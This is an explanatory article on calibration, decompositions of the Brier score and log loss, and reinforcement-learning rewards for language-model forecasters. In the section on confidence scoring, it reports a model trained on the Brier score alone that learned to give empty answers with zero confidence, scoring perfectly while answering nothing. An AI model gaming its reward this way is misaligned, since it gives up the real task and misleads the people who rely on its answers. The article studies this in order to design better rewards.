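Their worked example has eight cases, each with two features. Two models ignore the second feature and forecast 0.9 for the first four cases, three of which turn out positive. For the other four, two of which are positive, one model forecasts 0.3 and the other 0.4. On the modern scale, the models' Brier scores are 0.250 and 0.235. Both have an irreducible loss of 0.1875 and a grouping loss of 0.031, so the difference comes from their calibration errors, which are 0.031 and 0.016. The grouping loss arises because the models give the first four cases the same forecast, although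 the second feature separates two that are certain to be positive from two that are coin flips. Changing 0.9 to 0.75 for all four would remove that group's calibration error but not its grouping loss.

A calibration plot, which sets the stated probabilities against the observed frequencies, cannot show information loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which the chances are 0.9 and 0.1 and the model, like forecaster B, always forecasts 0.5. B's points lie exactly on the diagonal, yet B's score is 0.16 higher than A's, and all of that difference is information loss.

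Charpentier and Fernandes Machado conclude from the split that recalibrating a model's outputs can reduce only the calibration error. Reducing the information loss requires a model that keeps more of the information in its inputs, and reducing the irreducible loss requires better data. That loss is irreducible only given the information available, so part of it would become reducible if someone could observe more about each case.

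Information loss is harder to measure than calibration error and resolution because it depends on the true probabilities, which are known only in simulations. The other two require only forecasts and outcomes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model as a stand-in for the true probabilities, but any error in that model carries over to the estimate.

They also note that averaging several calibrated forecasters usually produces a miscalibrated one. In the running example, the average of A's and B's forecasts is 0.7 on the likely half and 0.3 on the unlikely half, the same as D's forecasts. A and B each have no calibration error, but their average has a calibration error of 0.04 because B's uninformed forecasts pull A's well-founded probabilities towards 0.5.

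### Estimating the parts from real forecasts

Murphy's formula works without changes if a forecaster uses a few round probabilities many times each. Most models give a slightly different probability to every question, so each group contains a single question and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Recalibrating such groups replaces every forecast with the actual outcome. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that resolution and uncertainty then cancel out, so the calibration error equals the entire score.

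The usual remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat each bin as a group, but wide bins hide errors. If we put all 100 questions of the running example in a single bin, every forecaster's average forecast equals the event's frequency, 0.5, so all four look perfectly calibrated, even the overconfident C. The parts also no longer add up to the average score, since A's would sum to 0.25 instead of 0.09.

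Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, compared the Brier score with the sum of its three parts on 4,928 forecasts of whether Pacific sea surface temperatures would be above normal. The score was 0.19, and with few bins the sum exceeded it by up to 25%. They showed that two more terms, which describe how forecasts and outcomes vary within the bins, account for the difference. They add these terms to resolution because, they argue, simple recalibration can't easily remove them. Siegert's method, which uses score differences, counts them as calibration error instead. Both conventions give an exact total, so two analysts can correctly report different calibration errors for the same forecasts.

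Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance alone makes frequencies differ from probabilities. If a calibrated forecaster says *p* on *n* questions, the expected squared gap between *p* and the observed frequency is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For ten questions at 0.9 that is 0.009, more than C's real calibration error of 0.0081. With ten questions per bin, a calibrated forecaster would look about as badly calibrated as C. The same noise spreads out the group frequencies, which inflates the estimate of resolution. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* concludes that splitting an observed score in this way overestimates how much recalibration could achieve.

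In 2020, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a method that avoids choosing bins, in the earlier of two papers titled *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. To show how much the number of bins matters, they drew the calibration plot for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three plots looked drastically different.

Their solution is isotonic regression, which finds the best recalibration that never maps a higher forecast to a lower probability. A simple algorithm sorts the questions by forecast and starts with each outcome as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next, the algorithm merges the two, and it continues until the averages never fall from one block to the next. The remaining blocks are the bins.

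Suppose the forecasts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Only the second and third outcomes are out of order, so recalibration replaces both of those forecasts with their average outcome, 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, with a Brier score of 0.1. The original forecasts score 0.172, and forecasting the base rate of 0.6 every time scores 0.24. The calibration error is therefore 0.172 − 0.1 = 0.072, the resolution is 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.14 and the uncertainty is 0.24. The original score is the calibration error minus the resolution plus the uncertainty, or 0.072 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.172.

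Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that neither calibration error nor resolution can be negative under this method, whichever proper score one uses, and that no other non-decreasing recalibration scores better on the same data. The results match Murphy's whenever the observed frequencies rise with the forecasts. They differ for the forecaster who had the halves backwards, because isotonic regression cannot reverse the order and so merges everything into one block at 0.5. The calibration error is then 0.48 and the resolution is zero, compared with 0.64 and 0.16 under Murphy's method. The new values are better if resolution is meant to measure useful ranking rather than information in any form.

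Applied to the rain forecasts at Niamey, the method gave these results:

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.266 |
| Extended climatology (a reference) | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.232 |
| Statistical model | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.206 |

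The ensemble, a set of 52 runs of a world-leading weather model, did worse than the base rate, which would have scored 0.244. It separated wet days from dry ones better than the climatology did, but its poor calibration outweighed that advantage. Statistical correction removed most of the calibration error but also some of the resolution. A perfect recalibration in hindsight would have lowered the ensemble's score to 0.200, better than the statistical model's actual score. That figure is certainly too optimistic, because the recalibration would be fitted to only 86 days.

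Isotonic regression removes the arbitrary choice of bins but not the noise. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw bands around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's plot would deviate from it by chance. They assume that the questions are independent, which is doubtful when many questions depend on the same election or war. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration on one set of data and judging it on another.

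*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares many forecasters at once by plotting each one's resolution against its calibration error, with parallel lines joining points that have equal scores. In a contest to forecast solar flares, the plot shows whether a weak entry needs recalibrating or better information.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often report a different measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts forecasts into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. In the running example, the ECE is zero for A and B, 0.09 for C and 0.20 for D.

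B's perfect result shows that ECE is not a proper score, since someone who knew the true chances would score no better by reporting them than by repeating the base rate. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating classifiers, reports ECE with 15 bins but warns that a classifier that ignores its inputs can get a perfect ECE of zero. It adds that a very high ECE still indicates a problem.

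On finite data, ECE can penalise honest forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an ECE of at least 1/3, while the ECE of one who always says 0.5 shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. This can happen if the true probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Each question is then its own group, and an honest forecast is always at least 1/3 away from an outcome of 0 or 1. According to the paper, always forecasting the base rate also scores at least as well as forecasting the true probabilities on all previously known calibration measures, including some designed to avoid the defects of ECE.

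ECE can also jump when forecasts barely change, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out. Suppose B forecasts 0.501 on the likely half and 0.499 on the unlikely half. If each forecast value is its own group, B's ECE rises from 0 to 0.399. Ten equal bins give the same result because one of their edges is at 0.5. With 15 equal bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the ECE stays at 0. The Brier score moves only from 0.250 to 0.249, because its calibration error and resolution rise by almost the same amount and nearly cancel.

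Estimates of ECE are also biased. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows that the binned estimate tends to be too high, and that this bias shrinks with more data. A model tested on 20,000 questions will therefore tend to get a lower ECE than an equally well calibrated model tested on 200.

Researchers know about these defects and report ECE anyway. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges that the result depends on the number of bins and that a model which is usually right can get a low ECE by being uniformly confident. It keeps the measure because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it. Ferrer and Ramos object that papers usually report ECE alongside accuracy, which doesn't settle which model to use when one has the better ECE and another the better accuracy. They would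 judge models by the average proper score alone and use calibration measures only during development, to decide whether a model needs recalibrating. For that purpose they prefer the score's own calibration error, because it equals the improvement that recalibration would bring. Their argument is convincing for choosing between models, but a developer who wants to know why a model scores badly still needs the separate parts of the score.

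### Gaining calibration without losing resolution

Forecasters can usually fix poor calibration afterwards, but the correction can't add resolution. Zhu and Ebert make this point about weather forecasts, and it holds for any proper score. A careless correction can also destroy resolution. For example, replacing all of C's forecasts with 0.5 would remove both the calibration error and all of the resolution.

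Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart call doing this properly "calibeating". A new forecaster calibeats an existing one if its score is no worse than the existing forecaster's refinement loss, which is the score with the calibration error taken out. Each time the existing forecaster states a probability, one of their methods looks up the earlier occasions with that same probability and forecasts the share of them on which the event happened. Applied to C, this soon replaces 0.99 with something near 0.9, and the average Brier score approaches 0.09. The method works as the forecasts come in, without a separate set of past data, and its long-run guarantee holds whatever the outcomes are.

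In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that if a procedure's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every bounded proper score. Calibeating under the Brier score does not carry over to other scores in general. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under a different bounded score. A and E illustrate how this can happen, because A's 0.090 is better than E's refinement loss of 0.100 on the Brier score, but E is ahead on log loss.

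Foster and Hart show that the running-average method works for all proper scores that change smoothly enough with the forecast. To cover every bounded proper score, the new forecaster must track each combination of its own forecast and the existing forecaster's, and calibeat that finer grouping. These results don't cover log loss, which is unbounded, but their earlier work adapted the method to it. If a procedure is calibrated, nobody who trusts its forecasts when choosing how to act could, in the long run, have done better by consistently choosing a different action whenever a particular forecast came up.

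## Training a language model on a score and testing it with the same one

If a model outputs a probability directly, the training program can use calculus to work out which changes to the model's internal numbers will lower the score. This doesn't work for a language model that reasons in words before answering, because the model picks each word partly at random and the probability only appears as text at the end. Developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each answer and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that received high rewards. Reversing the sign of a proper score turns it into a reward, because a lower score then gives a higher reward.

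In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on proper scores, without reinforcement learning. They can do this because the model, which sends court communications to the right office, gives its probabilities without writing any text. They point out that direct training reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the random variation that comes from sampling answers.

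### From a score to a reward

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a model, asked four times, answers 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Once the outcome is known, the training program computes the Brier score of each answer and compares it with the group's average. An answer's advantage is how much better its score is than that average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

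| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

Over many similar questions, 70% of which turn out yes, 0.7 has the largest average advantage, though it never has the largest on a single question. If the event happens, 0.8 has the largest advantage, and if it doesn't, 0.5 does. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows in general that the true probability has the largest average advantage. Subtracting the average score of a group of *G* answers multiplies every expected advantage by (*G* − 1)/*G*, which doesn't change which answer is best.

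The reward has to be a proper score. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalise overconfidence, the same defect that zero–one loss has.

### The cost of dividing by the spread

The usual version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which causes the distortion shown in the last column of the table. The standard deviation of the four Brier scores is 0.079 if the event happens and 0.146 if it doesn't, so dividing by it gives too much weight to cases where the event happens, and a forecast of 0.8 ranks above 0.7.

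Bereket and Leskovec first measured the damage in a simulation. Its 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model learned from log-loss rewards which probability to state for each category. Without the division, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.002. With the division, the model gave 0.01, the lowest probability available, to every category with a true probability below 50% and 0.99 to every category above, and its ECE was 0.239. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, so it did not reveal the miscalibration.

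Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% with it and 68% without. The ECE of 0.292 was measured at the end of training, but the model's score on validation data had started to worsen early on, so stopping sooner would probably have limited the harm.

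*AlphaBet* reports the same comparison for GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, on prediction-market questions that mostly have several possible answers, so the Brier scores run from 0 to 2. With the Brier score as the reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. This exaggerates the effect on the probabilities, because unusable forecasts received the worst possible score, and the model trained with the division made 121 of them out of 3,188, against 3 for the other. With log loss as the reward, the numbers of unusable forecasts were close (10 and 13), and the gap was about as wide (0.779 against 0.687). The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the model worse under either reward. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. Most of the deterioration was in calibration error, and the share of questions on which the model's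 favourite option was right did not change significantly.

### Five proper rewards on the same questions

All strictly proper scores favour the honest probability, but they may still lead to different models after limited training. Benjamin Turtel and four colleagues tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, five times from the same starting point, changing only the reward. They used 7,076 yes/no questions built from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. For each question, the model saw summaries of articles published before the forecast date and wrote eight answers. The training program subtracted the average reward of the eight from each answer's reward, without dividing by the spread.

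Besides the Brier score and log loss, the team used three rewards that weight decision thresholds differently. The spherical score is the probability given to the outcome divided by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the forecast, and it weights a threshold of 0.5 almost three times as heavily as thresholds near 0 or 1. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 0.5, and Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to a threshold of 0.125. The team tested every model on 965 other questions, with five answers to each. The table shows log loss instead of the paper's log score, which has the opposite sign. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, and it is the only measure in the table for which higher is better.

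| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Log loss | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| *Base rate every time* | *0.204* | *0.598* | *0* | *0.5* |

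The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the share of test questions on which the event happened, 28.5%. Forecasting 0.285 on every question scores 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204, and forecasting the training set's rate of 27% scores the same to three decimals. The Brier-trained model's score of 0.165 is far better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5, but more than half of that difference comes from knowing that most of these events don't happen. The untrained model beat the base rate by 0.018, and the Brier-trained model beat it by 0.039, roughly twice as much.

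The gain over the untrained model is well established for this test set. The 95% confidence interval for the Brier-trained model's improvement runs from 0.012 to 0.031. The evidence is weakest for Beta(8,8), whose interval only just excludes zero.

The ranking among the rewards is much less certain. The Brier-trained and log-trained models differ by 0.0005 on the Brier score, and each comes from a single training run. When the team repeated both conditions with three random seeds, the order reversed, and the average Brier scores were 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward. The three Brier-trained runs alone ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The log reward's advantage in calibration looks more reliable, since its average ECE over the three seeds was 0.043, against 0.066 for the Brier reward. The ranking also depends on the testing method. When the team counted only one answer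 per question, the Beta(2,8) model had the best Brier score.

Training on a score did not always make a model the best at that score. The team tested every model with all five scores, and only the Brier-trained and log-trained models came first on the scores they were trained on. On the spherical score, the Brier-trained model came first and the spherical-trained model third. The model trained on Beta(8,8) was the worst of the five trained models on that score. A developer who wants good forecasts at thresholds near 0.5 therefore can't assume that a reward concentrated there will produce them, at least with this much training.

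The team used one base model, one dataset and one set of training settings, and ran three of the five rewards only once. Average answer length also varied widely, from 363 tokens (short pieces of text) for the spherical model to 2,692 for Beta(8,8), so the models used different amounts of computation. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions. The company has an interest in showing that this kind of training works, but no obvious stake in which reward performs best.

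### Bias, information and noise

To find out why the scores improved, Turtel's team also separated the effects of bias, information and noise, using a method that two of them, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had published with others in 2021. The method assumes that a hidden quantity decides each event and that every forecast reflects a reading of that quantity. Bias is a constant tilt of the readings towards yes or no. Information is the part of the readings that follows the hidden quantity. Noise is variation in the readings unrelated to that quantity, as when a model gives the same question a probability of 0.3 on one attempt and 0.5 on the next.

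The three parts below are estimates that assume normal distributions. Their sum differs from the observed improvement by one to two percentage points, whereas Murphy's calibration error, resolution and uncertainty add up exactly to the observed score. Each figure is an improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative figure means that the trained model was worse in that respect.

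| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Log loss | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

The Brier-trained and log-trained models reach almost the same total, but the Brier-trained models' answers carry more information and the log-trained models' answers are steadier. This difference held across the three-seed repetition, while the order of the Brier scores did not. Averaged over the seeds, both had an AUROC of 0.7395, so the Brier models' extra information and extra noise seem to cancel out when a single answer is used to rank the events.

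Noise matters less if one can ask the model several times. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. The larger gain for the Brier-trained model fits the finding that its answers were noisier. Someone who acts on a single answer has more reason to prefer the steadier log-trained model.

Most of the gain under every reward came from reduced bias. The trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the untrained one, which suits this question set because the answer is usually no. The same tendency might worsen their scores on a test set where 60% of the answers are yes.

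Recalibration can fix this kind of error without reinforcement learning. Shifting all the forecasts in a bin by the gap between their average and the observed frequency lowers the bin's Brier score by the square of that gap. The untrained model's ECE, which is the average gap, was 0.1099. The average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap, so such shifts would have improved the model's score by at least 0.012, more than half of the 0.021 gained by training on the Brier score. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the test outcomes in hindsight. Still, the study compares its trained models only with the raw untrained model, and recalibrating that model would provide a simple and much stronger baseline. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends comparing proper-score training with a separate calibration step, using the same data, model and computing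 budget. Recalibration that preserves the order of the forecasts can't improve the AUROC, which training raised only modestly.

*AlphaBet* uses an experiment to separate the sources of improvement. Its model searches a news archive before forecasting, so a better score could come from finding better articles or using them better. The researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search. The articles found after training improved every model's Brier score, by 0.011 to 0.016. When both were given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. With no articles, it still led by 0.035.

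### When the training score is a fair test

A developer can test a model with the same proper score used to train it, but the test needs questions whose outcomes the model has never seen. A model that memorised the outcomes of the 100 questions in the running example would get a Brier score of 0 on them, while forecaster A, who knows the true chances, gets 0.090.

For language models, this includes the text they learned from before their forecasting training. That text may already contain the answers to questions about past events, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns. *AlphaBet* addresses this by separating the data by date. Its training forecasts start in August 2025, after the base model's release, and its test events close between March and May 2026, after all the training events. Turtel's team hid later news from the model when it forecast, but their description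 of the data gives no date that separates the training questions from the 965 test questions. If the two sets overlap in time, related questions about the same war or election could appear in both, and the test would be easier than forecasting new events.

Developers also need a test set that they haven't used to make choices. Suppose they save twenty equally good versions of a model, and the test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the chance errors are independent, the version with the best score will look about 0.004 better than it is, which is several times the gap between the Brier and log rewards. *AlphaBet* uses a separate validation set of 80 events to choose among saved versions and settings. Turtel's team fixed the settings and the number of training steps for all rewards and used the test questions only for the final evaluation.

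It also helps to report a second proper score that weights the decision thresholds differently. The Beta(8,8) model improved the Brier score by 7% over the untrained model but improved log loss by less than 1%. A reader who saw only the Brier score would miss how little the model had improved at the extremes, where log loss is most sensitive. If a model improves on both scores, the gain is less likely to depend on one choice of weights.

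Some proper scores can't serve as a test, even on new data. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that predicts several words of text at once, as a list of numbers. A separate compression program converts text into these lists. Shao and colleagues train the model on a strictly proper score based on distances between lists. The size of the distances depends on the compression program, so the same loss can mean different things for models that use different programs, and they call it unsuitable for evaluation.

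The test instead uses a version of the Brier score, estimated from two samples of the model's text. The estimate adds 1 for each sample that matches the real text and subtracts 1 if the samples match each other. Its average equals a reversed Brier score, so higher is better, and computing it doesn't require the model's probabilities. The test applies this to sequences of one to four tokens and combines the results. On ordinary language models, the combined score follows log loss closely, with a correlation of −0.966. That supports its use as a common measure, though the check covered only models for which log loss was already available.

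### Choosing when to stop

Developers often train a model over the same data many times and keep the version with the lowest loss on validation data, a practice called early stopping. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this often picks the wrong version. The loss, they explain, has two parts that reach their lowest points at different times: calibration error, and refinement loss, which is the loss that remains after perfect recalibration.

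In a typical neural network, calibration starts to worsen before refinement does. Once the model can separate the training examples almost perfectly, it lowers its training loss by becoming more confident, which makes it overconfident on new examples. It may still be getting better at telling the cases apart. Suppose the calibration error is 0.01 and the refinement loss 0.10 after ten epochs, and 0.04 and 0.09 after thirty. Early stopping keeps the model from the tenth epoch because its total loss is 0.11, compared with 0.13 at the thirtieth. But if the developer recalibrates both models, the loss falls to about 0.10 for the tenth epoch and about 0.09 for the thirtieth, so the thirtieth is better.

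Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch by its loss after recalibration. They recalibrate by temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of a model's probabilities by one factor and converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. In the running example, a factor of 0.48 turns the overconfident C's forecasts into A's, and a factor of 2.59 does the same for the underconfident D. After each epoch, the program finds the factor that gives the lowest loss on the validation data and records that loss. The developer keeps the epoch with the lowest recorded loss and uses its factor in the finished model.

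The tests covered two image-recognition networks and three standard image datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. All versions received temperature scaling at the end, so the results differ only in the choice of epoch. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, log loss fell from 1.015 to 0.983 for one network and from 0.798 to 0.771 for the other, about 3% in each case. The Brier score and accuracy hardly changed. Log loss improved less on the two easier datasets, and one network showed no improvement on one of them.

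Berta and colleagues also tried 196 spreadsheet-style datasets with three types of model. Choosing by the recalibrated loss helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the advantage became clear only at about 1,600 validation examples. Their mathematical analysis of a simple model shows that refinement loss can reach its minimum before calibration error does if only a few inputs are informative, and ordinary early stopping then trains for too long. The analysis predicts reductions in log loss of up to 25% when the two minimums are far apart, much more than the image experiments showed.

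None of these experiments used a language model that forecasts events, so the size of the benefit for such models is unknown. These forecasters also tend to have little validation data. *AlphaBet*'s 80 validation events provide 344 forecasts at different dates, but forecasts of the same event share an outcome. With so few outcomes, luck partly determines which epoch looks best, whichever loss the developer uses. The recalibrated loss is also suitable only if the developer will recalibrate the model before using it, because the version with the lowest recalibrated loss may have worse raw probabilities than the one it replaces.

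## Scoring a model's confidence in its own answers

Developers often ask a language model to answer a question and then state its confidence, meaning the probability that the answer is correct. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the Brier score and log loss apply as before. For any given answer, a proper score still makes the honest confidence the best one to report. But unlike a model that forecasts rain or a ceasefire, this model influences the outcome because it chooses the answer, and a proper score doesn't stop it from choosing a bad one.

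### A perfect score for a wrong answer

Let *c* be the chance that the model's answer is right. If the model reports *c* as its confidence, its expected Brier score is *c*(1 − *c*), which is the entropy part of the score. A weather forecaster can't lower this amount, but a model that answers questions can lower it by switching to a different answer.

Suppose the model's best guess at the birthplace of a minor poet has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead answers "banana" with a confidence of 0, it gets a perfect score of 0. A poor guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported honestly, also beats the best guess, with an expected score of 0.09. Log loss also rewards worse answers, with an expected loss of 0.673 for the best guess and 0 for "banana".

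Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, showed that this happens in practice. They took a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, that answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero, and its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both 0.00.

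### Adding a point for a right answer

The repair is to give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. This is a reward, so higher is better. If the model reports a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is

*c* − [*c*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *c*)*q*²] = *c*² − (*q* − *c*)².

The second term is zero when the model reports *q* = *c*, so honest reporting is still best, and the expected reward is then *c*². This rises with *c*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The 60% guess now scores 0.36 on average, and "banana" scores 0.

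| Chance that the answer is right | Expected Brier score | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.225 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.311 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 | −0.073 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.575 |

One point is the smallest bonus for a right answer that keeps the model from gaining by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus must be at least as large as the greatest amount by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong answer at the same confidence. For the Brier score, that difference is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which is at most 1. With a bonus of half a point, an answer with probability *c* of being right would have an expected reward of *c*(*c* − 0.5), so a deliberately wrong answer would beat any guess with less than a 50% chance.

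The bonus also gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.05 in both cases. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out the related weakness that right and wrong answers earn the same reward when confidence is zero. One of its remedies is to give the Brier score a weight of one third, which makes the expected reward (2*c* + *c*²)/3. This rises with *c* at a rate of at least two thirds, however hard the question is.

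No finite bonus fully fixes log loss, because its penalty for a right answer with very low confidence has no limit. With a bonus of one point, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any guess with less than about a 65% chance of being right. With a bonus of five points, that threshold falls to about 2%, so a large bonus makes the problem rare.

Damani and colleagues tested the difference on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Trained with the Brier version of the reward, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. Trained with the log loss version, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and got none right. On HotpotQA, where confident answers are more often possible, the log loss version reached an accuracy of 59.5%, against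 62.1% for the Brier version.

### Training on correctness and confidence together

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. To vary how much the model could know, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They compared the combined reward with a reward for correctness alone, and with training a second model of the same size to judge the first model's answers. The last three columns of the table give averages over six datasets on other subjects.

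| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy on other data | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness alone, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

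The model in the second row was rewarded only for correctness. It was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37. A model that always reports complete certainty would get exactly these numbers, since its Brier score is 1 on each wrong answer and 0 on each right one, and its ECE is the gap between 100% confidence and 63% accuracy. The reward did not depend on the model's confidence, so training did nothing to discourage overconfidence.

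The problem is worse for a model that spreads its probability over a list of options, draws one, and gets a point if that option is right. Its expected reward is the probability it gave to the right option, which, like absolute error, pushes all the probability onto one option. *SanSi* (2026) corrects this by subtracting the drawn option's stated probability from the reward, so that on average training follows the Brier score.

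The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and improved the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Most of this gain came from lowering the model's confidence overall. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.62, the model's own accuracy, would have scored about 0.235. Only the remaining 0.025 or so reflects an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar subjects, with an ECE of 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still high.

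On mathematics, the combined reward matched correctness-only training in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model did at least as well, with the same ECE and a slightly better Brier score, though this approach requires running two large models. The HotpotQA results held for two other small models, with accuracy within a point of correctness-only training. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

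The improvement came mainly from the reward. When the researchers told the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained on the combined reward to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

### Training confidence with the answer held fixed

Another way to remove the incentive to answer badly is to score only the confidence, after the model has given its answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *ConfTuner*, with a model that ends its response with a percentage. The training program reads how likely the model is to write each percentage from 0 to 100, then averages the percentages' Brier scores, weighted by those likelihoods. This needs no reinforcement learning, because the program can read the probabilities directly.

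Since the answer is fixed, *c*(1 − *c*) is constant, so training can lower the expected Brier score only by moving the stated confidence towards *c*. Li and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the percentage closest to *c*.

Three models trained on HotpotQA were tested on that dataset and four others. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method worked poorly on Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.42. The loss does not reward better answers, but training can still change them because the same internal numbers produce both the answer and the confidence.

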